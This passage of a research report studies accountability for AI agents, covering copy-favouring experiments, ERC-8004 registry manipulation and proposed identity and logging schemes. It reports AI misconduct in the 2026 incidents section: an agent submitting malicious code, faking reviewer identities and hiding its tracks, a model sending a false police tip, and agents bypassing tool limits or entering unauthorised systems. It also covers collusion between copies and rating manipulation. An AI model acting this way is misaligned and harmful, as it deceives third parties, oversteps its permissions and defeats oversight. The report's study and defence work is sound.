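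| Evaluation on average credits | Becomes much less generous | Becomes less generous | Favours its continuation and forks |

Sol usually accepted its own shutdown to give its continuation 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. It also often let its continuation shut down to get 100 credits for itself. Perrault and Wilder explain that in both choices, Sol acted as if only its and its continuation's combined total mattered. With less similar partners, it acted more out of self-interest, and a public record made it share more. But the record didn't make it more willing to shut down for a partner, or less willing to let a partner shut down.

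Fable was generous to almost everyone and accepted its own shutdown to keep a partner running. The main exception was that Fable was more willing to let a partner shut down if that partner spent spare credits on video games. Public records had little effect on Fable, probably because it was already so cooperative. When the choice was public and involved shutting itself down for its continuation, Fable refused to answer in 43 of 48 cases, so the result for that condition rests on five answers.

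Several changes in Sol's behaviour barely appeared in the summaries of its reasoning, so a marketplace that relied on agents' stated motives could miss such changes.

Perrault and Wilder warn that current models don't have firm dispositions of this kind, and that a different framing or suggested role can change their behaviour dramatically. They treat the gap between "continuation" and "fork" as evidence of concern for partners that seem close to the model, but it also shows how much can depend on one word. They present the results mainly as a demonstration of a method to use on future models with more stable dispositions.

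### Cooperation without concern

Copies may also cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice. Suppose two models get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a model that cooperates alone gets 0. If one model believes there is an 80% chance that its partner will choose as it does, and that the partner will otherwise defect, it expects 1.6 points on average from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because one model's choice doesn't cause the other's.

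Many language models nevertheless seem to reason this way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score for their partner's similarity to them in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching fully to cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. In their reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and rarely the common good, so copies could work together against a client without caring about each other.

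Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the researchers told them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Models also tended to rate others as very similar to themselves after reading the others' answers and reasoning. A cheat might therefore win cooperation by claiming to be a copy. Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on similarity signals that nobody can verify, and note that similar agents could collude against users or third parties.

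Models don't always favour a partner they are told is a copy. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models divide 10 points per round between themselves and a shared pot, and told some of them, falsely, that they were playing against themselves. When both players were instructed to prioritise collective welfare, the false claim made GPT-4o contribute about 2.3 points less per round. When both were instructed to be selfish, GPT-4o contributed about 3 points more. Most differences shrank to less than one point after the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the rules.

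### Copies as witnesses

None of these experiments had one copy report another's misconduct, but they give reasons to distrust such reports. A copy might value the other's success, or might stay silent because it expects the other to do the same for it. It may also be biased without intending to be. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that models tended to associate good words with the name of whichever model they took themselves to be.

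Suppose 10% of Tally's jobs contain a fault, and an honest checker finds and reports 80% of faults. After a clean report, the chance of a fault falls to about 2.2%. If the checker is a copy that hides half of what it finds, the chance falls only to about 6.3%.

Adding more copies may not help. A second honest checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would reduce the 2.2% to about 0.4%, but a second copy that misses exactly the same faults would leave it at 2.2%, even if both copies were honest. The theory of fake accounts deals with an operator who makes witnesses lie, whereas here the witnesses can mislead clients without any instruction from the operator. A marketplace should therefore count reports from several copies as roughly one report, and look for checkers that run on a different model for a different operator.

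### How much an agent must care about its successors

A copy of Tally that stops after one job has no reason to protect its record unless it cares about the copies that inherit it. The donation game from the theory section shows roughly how much it would have to care. Suppose everyone sees every act, and a copy values each later copy's payoff at w times its own. The condition for helping is then the same as in the earlier calculation of detection rates, with w in place of the chance of detection. With γ = 0.9 and permanent names, w has to be at least 5% when helping costs 1 and brings a benefit of 5, and at least 19% when the benefit is 2. A little concern can be enough because one bad act would harm a long line of successors.

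Sol valued its continuation's credits as much as its own, which would easily meet both thresholds. But its concern for its partner changed with how the partner was described and the scoring method used, so a dishonest operator could weaken that concern by describing later copies as strangers.

Making an agent care more about its copies gives it more reason to protect a record it shares with them, but also more reason to hide their misconduct. A marketplace that pools copies' records should therefore rely on clients and unrelated checkers for evidence.

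## Field evidence: public agent registries and reported incidents

The experiments so far gave every agent a permanent name. Outside the laboratory, anyone can now register an AI agent under as many names as they like on a blockchain, a public database that many computers maintain together and whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed. Anyone else can rate the agent. By May 2026, people had registered about 173,000 agents this way and posted about 155,000 ratings. Clients can learn very little from most of these entries about how an agent behaves.

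### How ERC-8004 works

The registries follow an open standard called ERC-8004, or "Trustless Agents". According to a developer guide by Singh (2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on two blockchains with lower fees, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. The standard defines three registries.

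The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which its owner can sell or give away. The token points to a file with the agent's name, description and contact addresses. The owner can point the token to a different file at any time. Ratings therefore attach to the registered identity described in the first section. Tally would keep its ratings even if its operator changed its model or sold its token.

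The reputation registry holds the ratings. A client posts a number and up to two labels for what it measures, such as uptime, and can link to evidence such as a receipt. Withdrawing a rating marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it, and anyone can reply to a rating. The florist could complain about Tally here, and Tally's operator could answer in public.

The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator might redo a job and forfeit a deposit if its verdict was wrong. This is the part of the standard meant for high-value jobs, but by mid-May nobody had put it into operation on any of the three blockchains.

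The reputation registry's only rule about who may post is that an agent's registered owner, and any account the owner has authorised to run the agent, can't rate it. The rule applies to blockchain accounts (wallets), not to the people behind them, so an owner can get around it by opening another wallet.

### Who registers agents

Xihan Xiong and colleagues, in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

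| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents whose owner never supplied a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

The third row implies that a client could try to hire roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted the services that owners declared and didn't test whether they worked. The other registrations are mostly placeholders, and few are likely to become working agents, since 92% of the Ethereum agents whose owners added a file after registering got it within a day.

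Many registrations came in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of all the agents, and 1% of wallets own 58.5% of all the agents. Some large registrants are platforms acting for their users rather than individuals claiming thousands of names. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred all but 66 of them to separate addresses. The number of wallets can therefore be lower or higher than the number of operators.

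It is also hard to tell which agents are copies. Xiong and colleagues found only 14,530 different descriptions among the roughly 99,000 agents that had a usable one. One template for a trading agent covers 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC. These could be thousands of copies of one working agent, separate customers' versions of a product, or names with no working agent. The standard doesn't require owners to identify the build each name refers to, so a client who wanted to pool the records of copies would not know which ones to combine.

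Reputations don't carry over well between blockchains either. Only 629 agents declare that they are registered on more than one. The scores of 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. An agent with poor ratings on Base could send its clients to BSC. Owners declare the links between registrations themselves, so an owner who wants to leave an agent's record behind can omit the link.

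### What the ratings measure

If a client looks up Tally and finds an average rating of 80, that number may not mean much, because reviewers can post percentages, response times or dollars of revenue in the same field. On Base, 730 ratings above 100 were revenue figures. Filtering by label doesn't solve the problem. The 19 Ethereum ratings labelled "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, presumably because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one.

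Reviewers also rarely show that they have dealt with the agent they rate. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Honest clients may not bother to attach a receipt, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that agents there commonly accept. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The check misses clients who paid in some other way or used a free service, but they are unlikely to account for most of the other reviewers.

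### Moving a score with a single rating

The registry returns the plain average of ratings from the reviewers a client's software chooses to count, rather than calculating an official score. An attacker whose rating is included can move that average to any value.

If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, they add up to nm. One more rating, x, makes the average (nm + x)/(n + 1). An attacker who wants the average to be τ sets this equal to τ and solves for x:

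x = (n + 1)τ − nm

Say Tally has 400 ratings with a mean of 95. A rival could bring the mean down to 50 with a single rating of 401 × 50 − 400 × 95, which is −17,950. The registry would accept this rating because it allows any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. A single rating can also raise a mean. An agent with three ratings averaging 40 can reach 95 with one rating of 260.

A long honest record gives an agent little protection, because the size of the negative rating an attacker needs grows only in proportion to the number of ratings the agent already has. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to 0.

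If the registry accepted only ratings from 0 to 100, an attacker would need n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up, to raise an agent's mean from m to τ, where n is the number of ratings the agent already has. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more to reach 90. But most agents have far fewer than ten ratings. The average is 2.0 on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent on each blockchain could reach 90 with one perfect rating, and that between 68% and 88% of agents would need five or fewer.

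Lowering a score under this limit is similar. A rival could push Tally's average from 95 to below 90 with 23 ratings of 0.

The only cost of posting a rating is the transaction fee, which had a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. Posting the 23 ratings against Tally would cost about six cents on Base.

The study compares this cost with the money agents on Base had received. Among agents whose payments the researchers could trace, the median was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one rating, and the mean was $16.74. Both figures leave out payments that passed through shared wallets or an escrow account. Few people would fake a review to win 70 cents of business, so either the manipulators hope for some other reward or a few agents earn much more. For an agent like Tally, which handles $15,000 a month, an attack would cost very little compared with the value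 of the business.

### Identifying reviewers with a common owner

A new wallet can't pay transaction fees until someone sends it some of the blockchain's currency. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for Sybil reviewers, meaning accounts that belong to one party posing as many. They found the account that first funded each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on back to a source. They treated reviewers with the same source as one coordinated group.

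| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on an agent's score | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

The last row covers only agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, because the researchers couldn't recalculate a score for the others.

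Wallets funded from the same source may have different owners. Two strangers who buy currency from the same exchange may both receive it from the exchange's wallet, and a platform may pay the first fees for all its users. The study excludes funding from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) but describes no similar step for exchanges, so it may flag some honest reviewers. It also misses operators who fund each wallet from a different source.

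The behaviour of the largest groups is stronger evidence. On BSC, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never did anything again. The funding test skips wallets funded by contracts, so the researchers found this group only by looking up who had used the contract.

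What these groups wanted is less clear. Almost three quarters of the ratings from the BSC group were exactly 70, an odd choice for somebody trying to make agents look good. On BSC, flagged ratings lowered the scores of agents that also had other ratings, and on Base they made hardly any difference. This could be fraud, or a platform filling or testing its own system. Deliberate inflation is easier to see on Ethereum, where flagged ratings added a median of 15.9 points to the scores of agents with a declared service, the ones a client might hire.

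On Base, only 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and the test flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as among ratings without one. Reviewers fill in this proof themselves and the registry doesn't check it, but 669 of the proofs contained a code that matches a real payment. Some operators may have been paying their own agents, as the earlier section on copies suggested they could, or the test may have flagged real customers whose wallets a platform had funded.

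The Sybil percentages are therefore rough estimates. Even if they are wrong, the average rating is unreliable, because a single rating can move it and hardly any ratings come with evidence.

### What the standard's designers intended

*ERC-8004* requires client software to supply a list of reviewers whose ratings will count, and warns that a raw average of everyone's ratings invites Sybil attacks. Clients can also filter ratings by label. More complicated scoring is supposed to happen outside the blockchain. The standard's announcement describes the registries as lightweight and leaves application-specific logic to other software. Ethereum's published version of the standard mentions agent scoring, auditor networks and insurance pools as things others could build.

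Asking for a list of reviewers is sound in theory because, as the maximum-flow example showed, a score that starts from accounts the client already trusts can resist any number of fake accounts. If the café's agent counted only reviews from suppliers it knew, the 80 wallets on Base would not affect it. But with two to seven ratings per agent, the café would usually find no reviews from anyone it knew. The standard's designers expected a layer of services that rate reviewers to fill this gap, but Xiong and colleagues report that no such layer exists yet. The Helixa project calculates its own scores for agents on Base and ignores the raw average, but only its own users benefit. Any scoring service that draws on the registry also has to work with the same unverified ratings.

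The researchers sent their findings to the Ethereum team that proposed the standard, and say that they revised the paper in response to its comments. They don't quote the team's reply, so readers can't tell whether it disputes any of the numbers. The designers could fairly answer that they built a public noticeboard and told people not to take the average at face value. A client who needs to choose a bookkeeping agent today is no better off for that. (The next section covers proposed repairs.)

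### What outsiders can see of commercial agents

Many widely used agents are commercial products whose makers are publicly known, but outsiders know much less about what the agents do. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, recorded the public information about 30 prominent agents. Developers had published no results from their own safety testing for 25 of them, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the model it runs on.

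These numbers count disclosures, so a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing looks the same as one that doesn't test. The index also found that most of the agents don't, by default, tell the people and websites they deal with that they are AI. This matters more for reputation, because a website owner can hardly complain about an agent that looks like an ordinary visitor.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

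In several incidents in 2026, investigators traced harmful acts to particular agents. The most serious happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models, allowed the agents to use the internet, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

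In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such acts, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. It used one of these identities to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the submission, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

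The agent carried out this small Sybil attack without being told to. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity, an option no agent in the earlier experiments had. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so anyone judging those accounts by their history would have been judging several running copies at once.

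The attack failed because people looked at the code and not at who was recommending it. Another GitHub user flagged the code as malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. Neither needed to know that the accounts were linked, that an AI was running them, or that the AI was part of a government test.

AISI found out separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious submission. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Over the next few days, it used automated searches and expert reading of the logs to work out which run had done what. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so it went on for up to three days before anyone at AISI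 noticed. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching these tests as they ran. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have found out much later.

AISI and GitHub then removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

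### What the incident says about the model

The run counts give some support for putting the incident on Mythos 5's record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned acts in nine of the model's 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run out of 35. But the Mythos runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left for them. Most of the acts also came from one agent's sustained effort.

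The 21% is also a poor estimate for a business that uses Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards, because AISI tested a different configuration. The filters were off, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI says that nobody can buy the models in the form it tested.

In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) examined why the model had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations and report the full results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

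Investigators can use logs to establish which agent did something, but these findings make it harder to establish why, because an agent's written reasoning is a much weaker guide. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could also make monitoring more difficult. For example, a monitor that accepted "this is only a simulation" as an excuse would have let the worst run continue.

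### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed less serious acts by its Claude models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around data restrictions, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of their tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

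Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, submitted a message through a form for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The message was written as if from someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description, but the page, which was about a homicide, didn't describe any suspect.

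The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the company told the police in the week of 9 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". They had flagged the message as spam and never passed it to investigators, so it did not harm the case. But its name and contact fields were blank, and nothing suggests that the police knew an AI had written it until Anthropic told them.

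It is also unclear which rule the model broke. Its instructions barred steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic reads the log as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. In another test, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

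Other cases are less clear. A state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token, and Mythos 5 used one to query a database that normally charges a fee. Some people would call this theft, and others would blame the agency. Somebody has to decide who was at fault before such an act can count against an agent.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during security tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 logs. That search missed some logs, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, when staff were collecting material for METR, an outside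 organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Incident | Who noticed | How they traced it | Time from act to discovery by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code and fake accounts | A GitHub user and the maintainer saw the code, and AISI saw unusual traffic | AISI's logs | Up to 3 days |
| False police tip | The police flagged it as spam, and Anthropic found the source | Anthropic's logs | 72 days |
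| Access to another organisation's system in January | Anthropic | Anthropic's logs | About 7 months |
| Failed attack on a US Department of Education website | Transluce, a research laboratory | A presumed link to OpenAI | Unknown |

The cases in the first three rows have a definite answer because the operator had complete logs and chose to search them. In the last case, which The Insider mentions briefly, an outside laboratory detected the agents, and their link to OpenAI remained a presumption. For now, outsiders can sometimes see that something is wrong, but they usually need the operator's help to identify who is responsible.

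This would be a serious weakness in a case like Tally's. AISI and Anthropic gained little from their agents' misconduct and published it themselves. An operator who had ordered the theft from the florist would also have logs proving it, but would keep them private.

Probation periods and deposits have to last until complaints arrive. In 72 days, a hundred copies of Tally, each doing three jobs a day, would complete 21,600 jobs.

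US officials said on 9 October that AI companies must notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times. But companies can only report the incidents they find, and the public may still learn few details. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

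### What goes unrecorded

The registry data cover the first three and a half months of a new system, when many users may have been speculating, for example by claiming names that could become valuable or posting ratings in the hope of a later reward. Xiong and colleagues found that 83% of the web services with usable descriptions on BSC were about earning rewards or completing tasks to get them. Once real clients arrive, genuine reviews could outnumber fake ones, but fake reviews could also become more common because they would be more profitable.

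The data also don't show whether ratings affect anyone's choices, and manipulating scores does little harm if clients ignore them. The study didn't try to establish whether manipulated scores led clients to hire worse agents or lose money.

The main problem with incident reports is that they omit incidents nobody found. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. In the largest search described so far, Anthropic scanned about 481 million logs for signs of internet access after discovering the January incident, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic says the search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

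That result is reassuring but not conclusive, because finding known cases is an easier test than finding unknown ones. The reviewer was also a Claude model judging other Claude models, so it may share their blind spots.

The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents caused by their agents. One company searches carefully and finds eight, while the other barely searches and finds one. If both publish what they find, the careful company appears eight times worse, and clients who judged by the published totals would choose its competitor.

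## Proposals and standards for tying conduct to an accountable party

Tracing the incidents of 2026 depended mostly on the operators' own logs. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed many ways to change this. Most of the proposals are still designs, though some have prototypes or simulations and at least one rating service is running. None of the tests described below measured whether operators behave better once others can trace their agents.

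### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out three measures that later proposals have developed. One is the agent identifier, which marks an act as the work of an AI agent and can point to a particular agent. It could be a watermark on an image or an extra line of data in a request to a website. It can link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools, permissions and past incidents, and the people responsible for it. Somebody has to decide which acts need an identifier and who may see it. For example, a bank might need to know which agent is moving money, but a search engine might not need to know which agent is searching.

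Real-time monitoring software checks what an agent is doing and can pause it. If the company hosting Tally held any payment above $5,000 to a new account until the client approved it, the florist's $9,000 would have been held. Monitoring several agents together could also detect 20 copies each trying to move $9,000 on the same day, the kind of mass theft that pooled records may fail to deter. However, the software can't stop harmful actions that it fails to detect at the time.

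Activity logs record an agent's inputs and actions so that investigators can later work out what happened. Chan and colleagues point out that logs may have to outlast the agent, because harm can take a long time to appear. Investigators may also have to combine the logs of two agents if one continues the other's work, for instance when an operator gives a new agent the old one's memory and instructions.

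Companies that host agents are well placed to do all this because they already see the agents' inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home bypasses them. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud computing providers could help oversee large deployments that bypass these companies. They present the measures as options for further study and don't call for immediate adoption.

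### One payment and four sets of records

Suppose the florist's agent sends Tally a forged invoice. Tally starts two sub-agents. One reads the invoice and copies down a new account number, and the other tells the bank to pay $9,000 into that account. Four parties now have records, but none has a complete record of what happened.

| Party | What its records show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
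| Florist | Its agent sent Tally an invoice | What Tally did with it |
| Tally's operator | One sub-agent read a new account number and another paid it | Who forged the invoice |
| Bank | A program with access to Tally's account sent $9,000 | Which sub-agent acted, and for which client |
| Wholesaler | No money arrived | Where it went |

The bank identifies Tally by an access token, a string of characters which shows that an account holder has let a program use the account. Many websites issue such tokens under a standard called OAuth. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains why these tokens are not enough. Each one works for a single service, so the bank's token can't show that the same agent also logged in to the wholesaler's website. It also can't link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses don't solve the problem either, since they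 change and several users can share one.

The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues therefore proposes giving each running instance an ID, protected by cryptography so that others can't forge it. If Tally's sub-agents carried IDs that linked them to Tally, the bank could record which one had asked for the payment. The IDs help only if banks and other services recognise them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, recommends logging the whole chain of actions and handoffs. Each entry should name the running copy, the agent that started it, the client and the task. This report adds the exact build to that list, so that clients can judge the build later.

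Even with a complete log, investigators may not be able to tell which step caused the harm. Sometimes no single step did, because the harm came from a combination of reasonable actions. Investigators may also know which agent acted but not who authorised it, for instance when several people's agents share one login.

The institute recommends that when the agents belong to different firms, each firm sign its part of the log. A signature stops the firm from changing its account later, though it doesn't prove that an entry is true. If Tally's operator had ordered the theft, it could still sign a false log, but it would have to do so before knowing what the florist and the bank had recorded. Any contradiction between the records would remain as evidence.

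### Proving who authorised an act

Authenticated delegation means that an agent carries proof of who gave it authority and what that authority covers. The institute's advice draws on *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 report by South and colleagues. Its central idea is that authority should shrink at each handoff. The florist might allow Tally to pay listed suppliers up to $10,000. Tally would then let one sub-agent only read the invoice and the other only pay the invoiced amount into the wholesaler's listed account. The forged account number isn't on the list, so the payment would fail unless the florist approved the change.

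Agents should also check their authority when they act, not only when they start. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a company that tells its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

An agent without permission may also ask an agent with permission to act for it. Language models are prone to comply because they tend to treat anything they receive from another agent as a legitimate instruction. The paying sub-agent should therefore check what the florist has authorised rather than rely on the reading sub-agent's claim. When Tally shuts down, its sub-agents should shut down too, or they may keep making payments that nobody is watching.

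Companies have begun to release tools for parts of this. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes x401, a protocol that lets an online service ask for proof of who authorised an agent's actions. It also describes the American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol, which lets agents look up a deal's terms, its governing law and how to resolve a dispute. The second protocol would help when the parties disagree about whether an act was wrong, as with Tally's habit of paying suppliers late.

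Delegation controls limit what an agent can do and help settle who is liable. They give little information about how well the agent does its permitted work, which is what clients want to learn from a record.

### Binding a record to a tested build

To know whether a record describes today's Tally, clients need to know when the build changes. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* proposes an identity called BAID for this purpose. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from a file and that change completely if anyone alters one character. With H as the hash function, the identity is

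BAID = H(program ‖ H(configuration) ‖ responsible user ‖ random number),

where ‖ means joining pieces of data end to end, and the program enters in a committed form that doesn't reveal its code. The configuration can include the model's weights, its instructions, its permitted tools and its safety rules. When the operator updates the agent, the system calculates a new fingerprint from the old one, a summary of the change and the operator's signature. The versions therefore form a chain, and the operator can't quietly remove a link.

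The agent would prove that it matches its registered build when it starts, produce further evidence in batches as it works, and give a stronger proof of any disputed job. In a prototype with three common types of agent, producing a proof took about 39 to 48 seconds for small amounts of data and about three minutes when the last step covered 16 kilobytes. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. Producing proofs is too slow for every step of every job but practical for disputes. The test measured only speed, so it doesn't show whether a dishonest operator could get around the system.

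One obstacle is that many operators rent their model over the internet and don't have the weights needed to calculate its fingerprint. They would depend on the provider to report each update. Without those reports, the silent changes described earlier would go unnoticed even in a registry that used BAID.

A certificate could also list the tests a build had passed. Chan and colleagues warn in a 2025 paper that certifiers can be careless or have the wrong incentives. For example, TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking the sites, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

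### How large a change should reset the record

A fingerprint shows that a build has changed but not whether the change matters. Hu and colleagues would reset an agent's reputation after every change. If Tally's operator corrected the agent's instructions once a week, clients would never have more than a week of evidence, and the operator would have a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected. If reputation always carried over, the operator could switch Tally to a cheap new model and keep its record of 400 good jobs.

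This reference's own suggestion is that the marketplace could judge a change by running the new build on a sample of old jobs that the operator can't see in advance. As an earlier section showed, a sample of 300 would usually expose a build that makes errors on 1% of jobs. If the new build makes no errors, it could keep the old record for competence, however much of it has changed. Otherwise its record would start again. The operator's own record would continue in either case.

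Complaints need the same treatment. The sample should include the forged invoice that fooled Tally, and the florist's complaint should stay on the record until a new build refuses to pay that invoice.

Replaying old jobs is a poor test of honesty, because a build designed to steal only large payments would pass. After a major change, the marketplace could lower the amount Tally may handle, then raise it gradually. Competence and fairness may also need separate records, since Affonso's results suggest that updates change fairness more than competence.

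### Which copy inherits the record

If Tally's operator copies it to a second server, both copies have the same name, memory and history. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, propose rules for deciding which one is the authorised successor. In their scheme, a lasting agent consists of its identity, its memory and its "body", meaning its code, instructions and tools. The model and the server are replaceable, so an agent that moves to a new one is still the same agent. If its code is revised, it becomes a new version of that agent. A copy that somebody runs independently is a new agent with its own identity.

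When an operator moves an agent, the old copy stops accepting work and the system raises a counter. Cooperating services then reject any instruction that carries the counter's old value. The operator saves the agent's memory and unfinished tasks, checks them, loads them in the new location and lets the new copy resume. At most one copy should be able to act for the agent at any time.

Zhao and Zhao tested this on a small scale. Under supervision, an agent moved from one AI system to another and back five times. After an initial trial run, each attempt worked the first time. When the researchers deliberately interrupted a task, the system rejected an outdated reply and recorded the task as complete only once. They did not test whether the agent behaved the same way after moving, and warn that models may differ in competence and style.

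This definition conflicts with BAID, in which changing an agent's weights can change its fingerprint. Both can be useful, because succession rules establish who inherits Tally's debts, unfinished jobs and complaints, and clients can use a fingerprint to judge how well Tally's past work predicts its next job.

The rules also depend on the copies cooperating. A dishonest operator could keep the old copy running with its own login to the bank, and Zhao and Zhao say the bank would have to cancel that login to stop it. A marketplace could still refuse to let both copies claim the same 400 jobs unless misconduct by either counted against both.

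### Limiting what a group of fake accounts can take

Maximum flow, the scoring method described in the theory sections, keeps each fake account's score low but lets an attacker use the same trust many times. In the earlier example, Tally's operator could collect credit through 101 accounts after one honest job. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) prevents this reuse by making payments use up trust.

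Each link between two agents has a limit in dollars. Suppose the florist trusts the wholesaler with $12,000, the wholesaler trusts the café with $2,000, and the café trusts Tally with $5,000. If the florist has never dealt with Tally and this is the only route, AgentValve would refuse any payment from the florist to Tally above $2,000, the smallest limit on the route.

While a payment is open, AgentValve reserves its amount on every link of the route, so no other payment can use it. A good or neutral report from the payer releases the reservation, and a good one also adds the payment amount to the payer's direct trust in the provider. A bad report permanently removes the reserved amount from every link, so an agent that vouched for a cheating provider loses some of the trust that others place in it.

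If the café is the only honest agent that trusts Tally, Tally's accounts together can put at most $5,000 of honest agents' money at risk at once. Adding a hundred more accounts behind Tally would not raise this limit, because every payment to them has to pass through the café's link. The limit stayed the same in tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, whereas a system that counted positive ratings would have allowed 10,000 times as much. The limit follows from the mathematics, so these tests mainly show that the software works as designed.

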